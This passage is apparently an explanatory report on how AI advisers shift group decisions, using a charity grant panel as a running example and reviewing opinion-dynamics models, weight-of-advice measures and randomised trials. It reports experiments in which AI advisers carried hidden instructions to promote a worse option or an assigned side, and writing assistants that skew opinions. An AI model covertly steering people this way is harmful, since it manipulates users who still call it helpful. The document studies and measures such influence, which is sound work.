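| 0.5 | 9% (43.6) | 23% (49.2) | 33% (53.3) |

How firmly people hold their first view matters about as much as how far they trust the AI. But holding firmly to a first view limits the AI's influence only if people formed that view without the AI. Suppose the reviewers read the AI's score before writing down their own, and start at an average of 52 instead of 40. If they give their own first scores half the weight, the panel settles at 58.5 and funds B. The AI's score then affects the result twice, first by raising the reviewers' initial scores and again during the discussion.

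The result also depends on whether the model sets the weight people keep on their first view equal to the weight they give themselves in the discussion. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, set the two equal. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) leaves them separate, as the calculation above does. If they were equal, each reviewer would keep a weight of only 0.23 on their first score and the mean would settle near 59.9, which is enough to fund B.

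An AI can move the panel without giving a score. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) adapts the Friedkin–Johnsen model to writing assistants, which may change the opinion that readers see. Suppose an assistant polishes the reviewers' comments and makes each sound 10 points more favorable to B than its author is. Each reviewer reads two polished comments and knows their own view, so the average they take in is 6.7 points too high. Half-anchored reviewers settle at 46.7, while reviewers without an anchor gain 6.7 points every round until they reach the top of the scale. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same contrast in simulations with language models, which distort opinions slightly as they put them into words. The distortion built up into a confident wrong consensus among agents without an anchor and stayed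 small among agents that had one.

### How well averaging describes real groups

Friedkin and colleagues tested their model on groups of three or four students who had to divide up a resource, a task fairly close to a grant panel's. In one task, 34 groups divided new university posts among three departments. Each student wrote down a preferred split, discussed it with the group for up to half an hour, and then wrote down a final one. Each student then distributed 100 chips to show how much every member, including themselves, had influenced their final answer. The researchers used the chips as the model's weights and fitted no other parameters to the data.

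Predicted and actual changes of opinion had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85 across this and similar tasks. Between 85 and 92.5 per cent of people finished within the range of their group's starting positions, as any averaging model requires. For the grant panel, that range runs from 30 to 50 without the AI and from 30 to 80 with it, so an AI with an extreme view can move the panel to a conclusion outside the range of the reviewers' own starting positions.

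These correlations probably overstate how well the model predicts. The students handed out their chips after the discussion and were instructed to keep more chips the less the conversation had changed their answer, so the weights already contain much of what the model then predicts. The study does show that averaging describes what happened in these groups reasonably well, but a charity that wants a forecast needs the weights before the meeting.

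The panel's scores alone may not reveal them either. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes AI agents with an equation in which each agent puts some weight on the group, some on its own first view and some on a fixed opinion towards which it is biased. The half-anchored reviewers follow the same form of equation, with weights of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15 and a fixed opinion of 80. Someone who saw only their scores could not tell whether the reviewers were following an AI or had a private reason to drift towards 80.

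Assuming that the AI always repeats 80 is also a simplification, since language models often change their answers during a discussion. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted both models to discussions among AI agents. The fit was close for DeepSeek V3 agents but fairly poor for Mistral Large agents, so one set of equations may not describe every AI participant.

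### An AI that learns from the people it advises

Some AI systems take their views from the people they advise. A chatbot's developer may retrain it on text by people who have been using it, and an AI in a meeting may rewrite its summary after each round of comments. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, extend DeGroot's model to such an AI, which they call an aggregator. Two equations describe what it produces, here with *x* and *w* as before:

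*m*(*t*) = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ *x*ᵢ(*t*)

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ* *a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) *m*(*t*)

The training weight *α*ᵢ is the share of person *i*'s view in the AI's training data, and these shares add up to 1. *m*(*t*) is the average view in the data after round *t*, and *a*(*t*) is the AI's output. *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of its previous output that the AI retains, so a higher *ρ* means slower updating. For example, *ρ* is near 0 for an AI that rewrites its summary from scratch each round and near 1 for one that mostly keeps its first draft.

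A third equation describes how people use the output:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *β*ᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + *β*ᵢ *a*(*t*)

Here *β*ᵢ is person *i*'s reliance on the AI. The AI starts with no opinion of its own. Its first output, *a*(1), is the average of people's starting views, weighted by its training weights. During that step, the people have one round of ordinary discussion without the AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the people and the AI all end up with the same view. They judge this consensus by its learning gap, its distance from the simple average of everyone's starting views. The AI improves learning if it makes this gap smaller. This measure assumes that everyone starts with equally good evidence and that their errors are independent, so it suits a crowd of similar people better than a group of three specialists.

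Suppose the AI learns from the clinician alone, who starts at 30, and each reviewer relies on it with a weight of 0.3:

| Round | Panel, *ρ* = 0.5 | AI, *ρ* = 0.5 | Panel, *ρ* = 0.9 | AI, *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 37 | 35 | 37 | 31 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 36 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 36.3 | 36.2 | 34.1 | 32.0 |
| In the long run | 36.25 | 36.25 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

Without the AI, each reviewer has an influence weight of 0.33, and the learning gap is zero. With the AI, the clinician's influence weight rises to 0.58 and the learning gap to 3.75 points in the faster case, when *ρ* is 0.5. In the slower case, when *ρ* is 0.9, the weight rises to 0.83 and the gap to 7.5 points.

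The numbers depend on how quickly each side moves toward the other. In every round, the panel closes a share *β* of its distance to the AI, and the AI closes a share 1 − *ρ* of its distance to the panel. The AI's first output therefore has a share *β*/(*β* + 1 − *ρ*) of the consensus, which is 37.5 per cent when *ρ* is 0.5 and 75 per cent when it is 0.9. That output came entirely from the clinician, who also gets a third of the remaining share. As *ρ* approaches 1, the AI hardly moves and its first output's share approaches 100 per cent, as it was for the AI whose output was always 80.

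Learning from the clinician alone does harm in the first round. After that, the reviewers all have the same score, so it no longer matters whom the AI learns from, but an AI that learns slowly takes longer to unlearn what it learned in that round.

### Why slow updating can also help

The paper's main theorem seems to imply the opposite, since it favours slow updating. It concerns a majority and a minority, called "islands", whose members talk mostly within their own group. Majority views are reinforced as they circulate within the larger group, so even without an AI the majority has more influence than its numbers justify. An AI could in principle correct this if its training data gave the minority enough weight.

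Imagine that a larger charity consults 200 doctors and 100 patients, and that two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as a doctor and a patient. The doctors are 67 per cent of the people, but the model gives them 78 per cent of the influence. If everybody then relies on an AI with a weight of 0.3, the doctors' influence weight becomes:

| Doctors' share of the training data | *ρ* = 0.1 (fast) | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 (slow) |
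|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 86% | 89% |
| 67% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 58% | 53% |

Slow updating brings the doctors closer to the 67 per cent that their numbers justify when the data match the population, but takes them further away when the data favour one group too much. The theorem concerns whether good training weights exist, but the AI that learned only from the clinician had bad ones, and slow updating preserved them.

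Acemoglu and colleagues call an improvement robust if the same training weights improve learning whatever the amount of separation between the groups (within a range) and whatever each group's reliance on the AI. They prove that a whole range of training weights achieves this when *ρ* is above a threshold, and practically none do when it is below. Under the conditions of their proof, which include a wide range of possible separation, the threshold is at least 0.5, so an AI that keeps less than half of its previous output each round updates too fast for robust improvement.

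Their explanation is feedback. People's current views already reflect the separation between the groups, so an AI that tracks those views closely feeds the same distortion back to them. The doctors and patients show how this makes the AI hard to tune if nobody knows who will use it:

- If the doctors almost ignore the AI, a fast one (*ρ* = 0.1) helps only when the doctors make up less than 31 per cent of its training data.
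- If the doctors follow it almost completely and the patients almost ignore it, the same AI helps only when the doctors make up more than 74 per cent.
- A very slow AI (*ρ* = 0.99) helps in both cases, and in all those between, with any share from 57 to 75 per cent.

No training share works for the fast AI in both of the first two cases. The slow AI works in both because its first output determines nearly everything, regardless of who listens to it. Such heavy dependence on the first output is somewhat worrying, and a good reason to get that output right.

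The theorem may matter less for a panel of three, whose organisation knows its members, than for a public chatbot, whose developer has little idea who relies on it. Acemoglu and colleagues show in an appendix that when the separation and the reliance are known, some training weights help at any speed. If both groups give the AI a weight of 0.3, a fast AI improves learning when the doctors' share of the data is anywhere from 43 to 78 per cent. For a slower AI, with a *ρ* of 0.9, the range is 53 to 78 per cent, which leaves slightly less room for error. A panel also stops after a few rounds, and in the clinician example the reviewers stood at 37 after the second round at either speed.

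### Favouring the majority or the minority

In the model, an AI that learns mainly from the majority widens the learning gap. When there are two doctors for every patient, the AI always widens the gap if the doctors' share of its training is above 80 per cent, and the gap grows as the two groups become more separate.

Favouring the minority is less predictable. Suppose the doctors make up only 40 per cent of the training data, everyone relies on the AI with a weight of 0.1, and *ρ* is 0.5. The learning gap here is the difference between the doctors' influence weight and their share of the population:

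| Contact within groups, compared with contact across them | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as likely | 0.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 times as likely | 11.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 times as likely | 13.1 points | 20.0 points |

If the groups mix freely, the AI overcorrects because there is little to correct. At moderate separation, the correction is about right. If the groups hardly talk, too little of the doctors' view gets through to balance the AI, and the patients end up with too much influence. A developer who gives patients extra weight because it seems fair could therefore increase the distortion without knowing it.

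### One AI or several

Acemoglu and colleagues then compare a single AI for everyone with several local ones. They suppose there are two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one. For example, doctors might know whether a treatment works, and patients might know whether people could tolerate it. Each local AI learns about one topic from the group that knows it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does.

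In the model, local AIs improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI. With the 200 doctors and 100 patients, discussion alone gives doctors 78 per cent of the influence on the topic they are informed about and patients 22 per cent on theirs. The ideal is 100 per cent for each. If *ρ* is 0.5 and people give their own group's AI a weight of 0.3 and the other group's a weight of 0.1, these shares rise to 91 and 63 per cent.

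Replacing the local AIs with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. A global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so the doctors gain as much influence on the patients' topic as they do on their own. The doctors' share of influence on their topic and the patients' share on theirs therefore add up to 100 per cent. With local AIs, the two shares add up to more than that, so switching to a global AI must lower at least one of them.

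This result depends heavily on what the paper means by "global". It would not apply to a single system that gave doctors more weight on medical questions and patients more weight on daily life, though that system could reasonably be called global too. The local AIs also benefit from learning only from people who know the subject, which somebody would have to arrange in practice. The model supports using different sources for different questions, but it is much less useful for deciding how many systems a charity should buy. Acemoglu and colleagues offer theory without data, and suggest experiments that change an AI's training weights to see whether the effects appear.

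### What fixed weights leave out

A large weight can only partly represent a director's rank, because each person in these models has a single view. The models cannot represent a reviewer who says 80 to please the director but privately thinks 40, so they cannot distinguish compliance from conversion, where the reviewer's private view changes too.

Averaging models also can't represent bargaining, such as a statistician accepting B this year in return for A next year. A group also needs an approval rule to turn a mean of 49.2 into a decision. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) takes a step toward modeling this by adding feedback from votes to the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

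A more serious omission is how persuasive each argument is. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, acknowledge that their own averaging model assigns weights to people and leaves this out. For example, a reviewer who has checked the AI's reasoning and one who has copied its score can both have a weight of 0.3.

In one task, Friedkin and colleagues gave 104 people in 30 groups a budgeting puzzle with a single correct answer, and about a third of the people got it wrong on their own. Twenty-seven groups reached agreement, all on the correct answer. Averaging the members' answers would have led more groups to a wrong one. The model can fit this result only if everyone gives all their weight to whoever was right, and it doesn't explain why they would.

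Averaging cannot solve a hidden profile. If three reviewers each lean towards B, their average also favours B, even when the facts they hold between them favour A. So the models can show how strongly an AI shifts a panel's scores, but they would not account for an AI that changed the outcome by getting people to share what they know.

Finally, people learn whom to trust. Moussaïd and colleagues simulated groups of three that worked on a hundred estimates in a row. Members spoke one at a time, and each listener moved part of the way towards the speaker's estimate. After each task, members compared their own first guess with the first estimate each other member had said aloud. If the other member had done clearly better, they raised the weight they gave that member by a fixed step, and otherwise they lowered it. Members who spoke late had often heard others and improved their estimates before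 speaking, so they seemed more accurate than they were and gained influence. For this reason, groups did best when members marked down each other's performance slightly.

If each reviewer gives every speaker a fixed weight of 0.3 and everybody speaks once, the panel's mean ends at 50.9 whether the AI speaks first or last. If weights instead depend on experience, an AI that reads everyone's comments before giving a score could earn credit for what the reviewers told it, though nobody in these simulations was an AI.

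*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates how people's trust in an AI changes as they use it and hear from their peers. Talking to peers made people's levels of trust more alike but left the average about the same. The average moved when the best-connected people leaned the same way and everyone's trust was based on little experience. When the best-connected people were careful, average trust fell from 0.530 to 0.455, on a scale from 0 to 1, and overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272. When they were trusting, average trust rose only to 0.549. Overreliance hardly changed, because most people already trusted the AI enough to use its answers without checking them.

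## Measuring influence and deference before and after an AI joins

The averaging models can forecast how far an AI will move a panel only if somebody knows how much weight each reviewer gives it. A charity can estimate that weight, and find out what the AI did to its decisions, with an experiment in five steps:

1. Each reviewer privately records a view before seeing the AI's output or talking to colleagues.
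2. Some panels discuss and decide without the AI.
3. Chance determines which panels, or which rounds of the same panel, include the AI.
4. Each reviewer privately records a view again afterwards.
5. The charity compares what the panels decided, how they discussed it and how they felt about it, and keeps these three comparisons apart.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments of this kind in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Groups of three split a donation budget among three charities in each of three rounds. Everyone privately entered a split, the group exchanged typed messages for five minutes, and everyone entered a final split. One experiment tested two sets of instructions for an AI facilitator. Each group had one round with each set and one round without AI, in random order. Comparing a group with itself stops an unusually agreeable group from distorting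 the result, but habits can carry over from one round to the next. In rounds without AI, agreement averaged 93.7 out of 100 when the round came first and 97.6 when it came last. Randomizing the order spreads this carryover evenly across the conditions.

Their other experiment compared three AI models and had no rounds without AI, so it could show that one model produced more agreement than another, but not the effect of adding an AI.

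Reviewers' private views before and after show who changed their mind, as long as reviewers have no reason to keep pleasing their colleagues. Parisi and colleagues told participants that groups with closer final splits would have more say over a real donation of $7,200. This gave people who still disagreed a reason to enter the group's split, so some of the measured agreement may be compliance. A charity that wants to know what its reviewers believe should ask them when their answers have no consequences.

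### How far a reviewer moves

The weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first view and the advice that the person then travels. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the usual formula:

weight of advice = (final view − first view) / (advice − first view)

Suppose the statistician scores project B at 40, the AI advises 60 and the statistician ends at 52. The weight of advice is 12/20, or 0.6. It would be 0 if the statistician had ignored the AI and 1 if they had adopted its score. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets on individuals. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

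Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. If ten reviewers have an average weight of 0.3, all ten may have moved 30 per cent of the way towards the AI's answer, or three may have copied it while seven ignored it. Love and colleagues describe earlier work in which people's weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, and they recommend looking at the whole distribution.

The formula fails when the first view equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It can also give extreme weights when the two are close: a reviewer who starts at 59, hears 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 3. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treats undefined weights as missing, and changes weights below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Leaving out people who already agreed with the AI can miss some of its influence, since it may have made them more confident. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies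 yes-or-no predictions, asks people how confident they are before and after the advice, which would detect this change. For votes, a simple counterpart to the weight of advice is the share of people who switch to the AI's answer among those who first disagreed with it.

In a meeting, the statistician also hears from colleagues. Suppose the clinician argued for a score of 70. The statistician's 12-point move would fit a weight of 0.6 on the AI alone, 0.4 on the clinician alone, or 0.3 on the AI and 0.2 on the clinician. We can't tell from a single case which is right. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, estimated separate weights for two AI advisers from forecasts that 69 people made over several rounds, and found that people kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgement. This method works only if the amount by which the advisers disagree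 varies from round to round.

The panels without AI provide another way to estimate the AI's influence. If reviewers in both groups start at 40 on average, but those without the AI end at 46 and those with it end at 52, the AI accounts for 6 of the 12 points that its group moved. That is 0.3 of the distance to its advice, half of what the formula suggested, and it includes any influence the AI had indirectly through colleagues.

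### Letting a coin choose the AI's opinion

Taking an AI away often removes more than its opinion, especially if it also reads the files or does calculations. The randomised-lean test keeps the AI and varies only which side it takes. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent to help with a data analysis that contained several judgement calls, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure a farm's yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each analyst and each call, a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

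Suppose the charity tries this with 20 panels and two projects that both deserve funding. The AI favours A in ten panels, and eight of them choose A. It favours B in the other ten, and three of them choose A. The flip rate is the difference between these shares, 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. Fifteen of the 20 panels, or 75 per cent, chose the project the AI favoured, but half of the 20 would be expected to do so by chance if they had all ignored it. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, the flip rate was 72 points and the share who chose what the AI favoured was 86 per cent.

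The flip rate compares panels whose AI favours A with panels whose AI favours B, but it doesn't compare either group with panels that have no AI. If ten more panels without an AI chose A five times, then the AI's support for A raised the share of panels choosing A by 30 percentage points, and its support for B lowered that share by 20.

This test works without a right answer, so it suits grant decisions. The two options need to be about equally good, because otherwise the test also measures how well people resist bad advice. A charity should probably run it on past applications, since an applicant could reasonably object to losing an award because of a coin flip. It should probably also tell the reviewers about the test afterwards.

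A flip rate includes both persuasion and deference. The trial also measured how often the agent's lean led analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, which is closer to a measure of deference. The grant panel could look for reviewers whose written assessment favours A but who recommend B.

### Where the decision goes

Suppose the panel can divide its money among three projects. The table gives percentages of the budget:

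| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, before | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Statistician, before | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Patient representative, before | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| All three, after a discussion without AI | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| All three, after a discussion with AI | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Parisi and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two percentages. Before the discussion, the observed disagreement, between reviewers' figures for the same project, is 400. The disagreement expected by chance, between any two of the nine figures, is 500, so alpha is 1 − 400/500 = 0.2. Parisi and colleagues convert alpha to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 0.2 becomes 40 and full agreement becomes 100.

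Agreement rises from 40 to 100 in both discussions, so the AI made no difference on this measure, even though project A received half as much money with the AI. The directional shift captures this loss. It is an option's average final share in groups with the AI minus its average final share in groups without it, which here is −20 points for A and +10 each for B and C. If groups were randomly assigned to have the AI, a shift too large to be due to chance is evidence of steering, which means moving a decision in a particular direction whether or not agreement rises. In the charity experiments, some charities' shares shifted by up to 5.5 points although agreement did not change significantly.

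When a group chooses among many options, some shifts will look large by chance. Nine charities and two kinds of facilitator make 18 comparisons, and about one of them should pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if the AI has no effect. For this reason, Parisi and colleagues call their steering results exploratory. A charity running its own study can reduce the problem by writing down beforehand which shifts it will test.

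### Who speaks and who gets an answer

Parisi and colleagues measure inequality of speaking turns as the variance in the number of turns among a group's human members. Variance is the average squared difference from the mean, so if the three reviewers speak 10, 6 and 2 times, it is 10.7. If an AI then takes up enough of the meeting that they speak only 5, 3 and 1 times, the variance drops to 2.7, even though each reviewer's share of the human turns is unchanged. A charity should therefore compare shares as well.

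Turn counts also ignore what people say. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, use Group Communication Analysis, a method that compares the meaning of messages over time. It has six measures:

| Measure | What it describes | A reviewer who would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | How much a person contributes, whatever the content | Sends half the messages |
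| Overall responsivity | How far a person responds to others | Takes up the statistician's point about sample size |
| Social impact | How far others respond to that person | Makes a remark about the pilot that colleagues return to |
| Internal cohesion | How consistent a person's own messages are | Keeps coming back to cost |
| Newness | How far a person adds information instead of echoing it | Mentions a fact that nobody has raised |
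| Communication density | How concisely a person conveys information | Makes the point in eight words |

Choi and colleagues found that AI teammates participated more than humans but added less that was new. Newness is particularly relevant to a hidden profile, where the panel needs facts that only one member knows, but an irrelevant anecdote is also new. Social impact is different from influence, because a reviewer can provoke a dozen replies without changing anyone's score. Many automatic measures also rate "the budget is sound" and "the budget is not sound" as close in meaning.

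Another approach is to trace the words and ideas in a group's final consensus back to the humans or AI agents who introduced them, as *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) does. This works best for questions about wording, because measuring only copied text can miss disagreement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied security analysts who edited an AI's reports on possible attacks. Analysts who deleted the AI's recommendation still kept a median of 94.2 per cent of its draft, compared with 97.2 per cent for those who accepted the recommendation.

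### Counting groups instead of people

If three reviewers talk one another into B, their answers are not three independent pieces of evidence about the AI. When *m* people in each group give answers with a correlation of *r*, *N* people provide about as much evidence as *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The 675 people in Parisi and colleagues' comparison of instructions formed 225 groups. They would provide as much evidence as about 338 independent people if *r* were 0.5, and only 225 if every group agreed completely. Counting individuals makes chance differences look more convincing than they are, so the group should be the unit of analysis.

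Choi and colleagues' study randomly assigned 74 teams to work with or without an AI teammate, but its tests of Group Communication Analysis treat the 216 speakers (179 students and 37 AIs) as if they were independent.

Parisi and colleagues did plan by the group. Their formula for the number of groups is

*G* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

rounded up. Here *d* is the average difference between two conditions within a group, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If agreement rises 3.5 points more with the AI than without it, and this difference has a standard deviation of 10 points, *d* is 0.35. The value of *z*₁ depends on how strict the test is, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. Since several comparisons give luck several chances, Parisi and colleagues divided the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons:

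| | Comparison of models | Comparison of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected threshold | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 |
| *z*₁ | 2.394 | 2.241 |
| Effect to detect, *d* | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Calculation | 10.47/0.1225 = 85.5 | 9.51/0.0361 = 263.3 |
| Groups required | 86 | 264 |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Chance of detecting *d* with those groups | 69% | 73% |

For the comparison of models, they recruited 258 people, exactly enough for 86 groups, but they had to discard a whole group whenever one member left. At the rate they lost groups, they would have needed to start with about 109 to finish with 86.

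With the groups that finished, the chance of missing an effect of the planned size was 31 per cent in one experiment and 27 per cent in the other, instead of 20 per cent. A null result (no significant difference) is therefore weaker evidence that the AI has no effect, and weaker still as evidence against smaller effects. Agreement also had little room to rise, since at least half the groups without AI ended at 100.

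Giving a range of plausible effects is more informative than calling the result "null". Agreement rose 8.5 points with an AI facilitator that summarised and 7.1 points without AI. If we treat these as separate samples, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 3.2 points, which includes both no benefit and a modest one.

Few charities can assemble 264 panels. If twelve panels each work once with the AI and once without, and only one comparison is made, the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.81 and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. A small organisation would do better to have several panels replay old applications and to choose measures on which it expects a large effect, such as the flip rate.

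### Why asking people is not enough

Satisfaction is easy to measure, and it matters because reviewers who hate a process may leave. But people can be satisfied with an adviser that misleads them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred that option by roughly five to eight, and at least three-quarters of the people who used them called them helpful.

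People are also unreliable judges of their own independence. More than half of the analysts in the randomised-lean trial rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on investments, people with less expertise felt much more influenced than experts did. The two groups differed less in how far they moved towards the AI, and that difference was statistically significant in only some analyses. Experts rated the AI higher on moral trust but moved less, so a charity that used trust ratings to find its most easily influenced reviewers could pick the wrong ones.

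These answers still help explain a result. When a panel has a high flip rate, the remedy depends on whether its members all believe they decided for themselves or knowingly let the AI choose.

### When following the AI is right

A large influence is not in itself a fault. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that "overreliance" usually means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, so identifying it requires knowing the right answer. When there is a right answer, people often give advice too little weight. Bailey and colleagues note that moving halfway towards an independent estimate is a rational use of advice, and most of the averages they found are well below half. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the best weight for its advice is above 0.5. When its squared errors average a quarter of the reviewer's and the two err independently, the best weight is 0.8, and the statistician's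 0.6 was too low.

However, the weight on the AI's score that is best for each reviewer may not be best for the panel. Suppose the AI and three reviewers are equally accurate, with independent errors and an expected squared error of 100 each. A reviewer who moves halfway to the AI's score cuts their own expected squared error to 50. Without the AI, the average of the three reviewers' scores has an expected squared error of 33.3. If all three move halfway to the AI's score, the figure for their average is still 33.3, because counting the AI's opinion too heavily exactly offsets the benefit of adding it. If each reviewer instead gave the AI's score a weight of 0.25, the figure would fall to 25.

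A charity that knows how its past projects turned out can test for this by having panels score the old applications with and without the AI, then comparing the errors of both the panels' averages and the individual reviewers. It should separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, because a panel that follows good advice and rejects bad advice may have the same average weight of advice as one that does the reverse.

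## Giving a group an AI adviser

An AI adviser has no vote, but reviewers may well consult it individually before the panel meets and arrive with views it has shaped. Its effect on the panel therefore depends first on how closely each member follows its advice.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

In the randomised-lean trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, 50 analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service. They had data on farms that had chosen for themselves whether to join. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which also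 ran the trial. Turner lists the five decisions they faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | By their levels of productivity, with adjustments | By how much their productivity changed |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | All equally |
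| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent argued for whichever option the coin flip had given it, but had hidden instructions to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time.

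The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, but this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.069). The 95 per cent interval ran from roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be nil or large. However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The four choices probably affect the recommendation by changing the estimate, which leaves analysts little to decide once they compare it with the board's threshold.

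Something similar could happen on the grant panel. If the AI persuades the reviewers to judge projects by cost per patient, they can argue freely about A and B and still choose the one that costs less per patient.

Cornelißen's account also suggests how the agent gained so much influence. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side gave it up 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

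The analysts seldom mentioned the agent when they later justified their choices, but 77 per cent repeated one of its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. They may not have been hiding its influence, since someone explaining why yield per hectare is the right measure will naturally talk about farming rather than the agent. This is still a problem for a panel, because two reviewers who repeat the same argument from the AI will seem to have thought of it independently.

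The trial is stronger evidence of influence than of deference. Its closest measure of deference was whether analysts recommended a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The agent's lean made this 23 points more likely, but the result is inconclusive (p = 0.110).

The study has other limits. It used only one task, with artificial data, and the agent had instructions to take a side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun.

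People may be no freer with an agent that has no such instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. Suppose two analysts work separately with agents that share this default, and each analyst follows the default on 86 per cent of decisions. They would make the same choice on all four analytical decisions 33 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if each tossed a coin for every decision.

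The agent also improved the analyses and saved time. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or programming, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If a charity banned the agent to keep its reviewers independent, their analyses might be more independent but contain many more errors.

### Whether expertise protects

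Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far analysts in the trial followed the agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) seems to contradict this. In it, 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often resisted delegating, and completed less because they broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work.

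The two findings are compatible if expertise mainly helps people find mistakes. An expert can spot an invalid calculation, but a choice between two defensible measures contains no mistake to find. Much of a grant panel's work involves choices like this, so the statistician may catch the AI's errors in arithmetic and still accept its view of what counts as a good outcome. This explanation is plausible but only tentative, because one study had just 20 people and the other 50.

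An adviser can also move people towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Sabour, Liu and colleagues' experiment with 233 people, the advisers with a hidden aim shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points on financial questions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and by up to 20 on emotional ones, such as how to deal with a fight with a friend.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

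A reviewer can also decline to judge. The clinician might say that the pilot data are too thin to score, and the panel could then ask the applicants for more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In some conditions, people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

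| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

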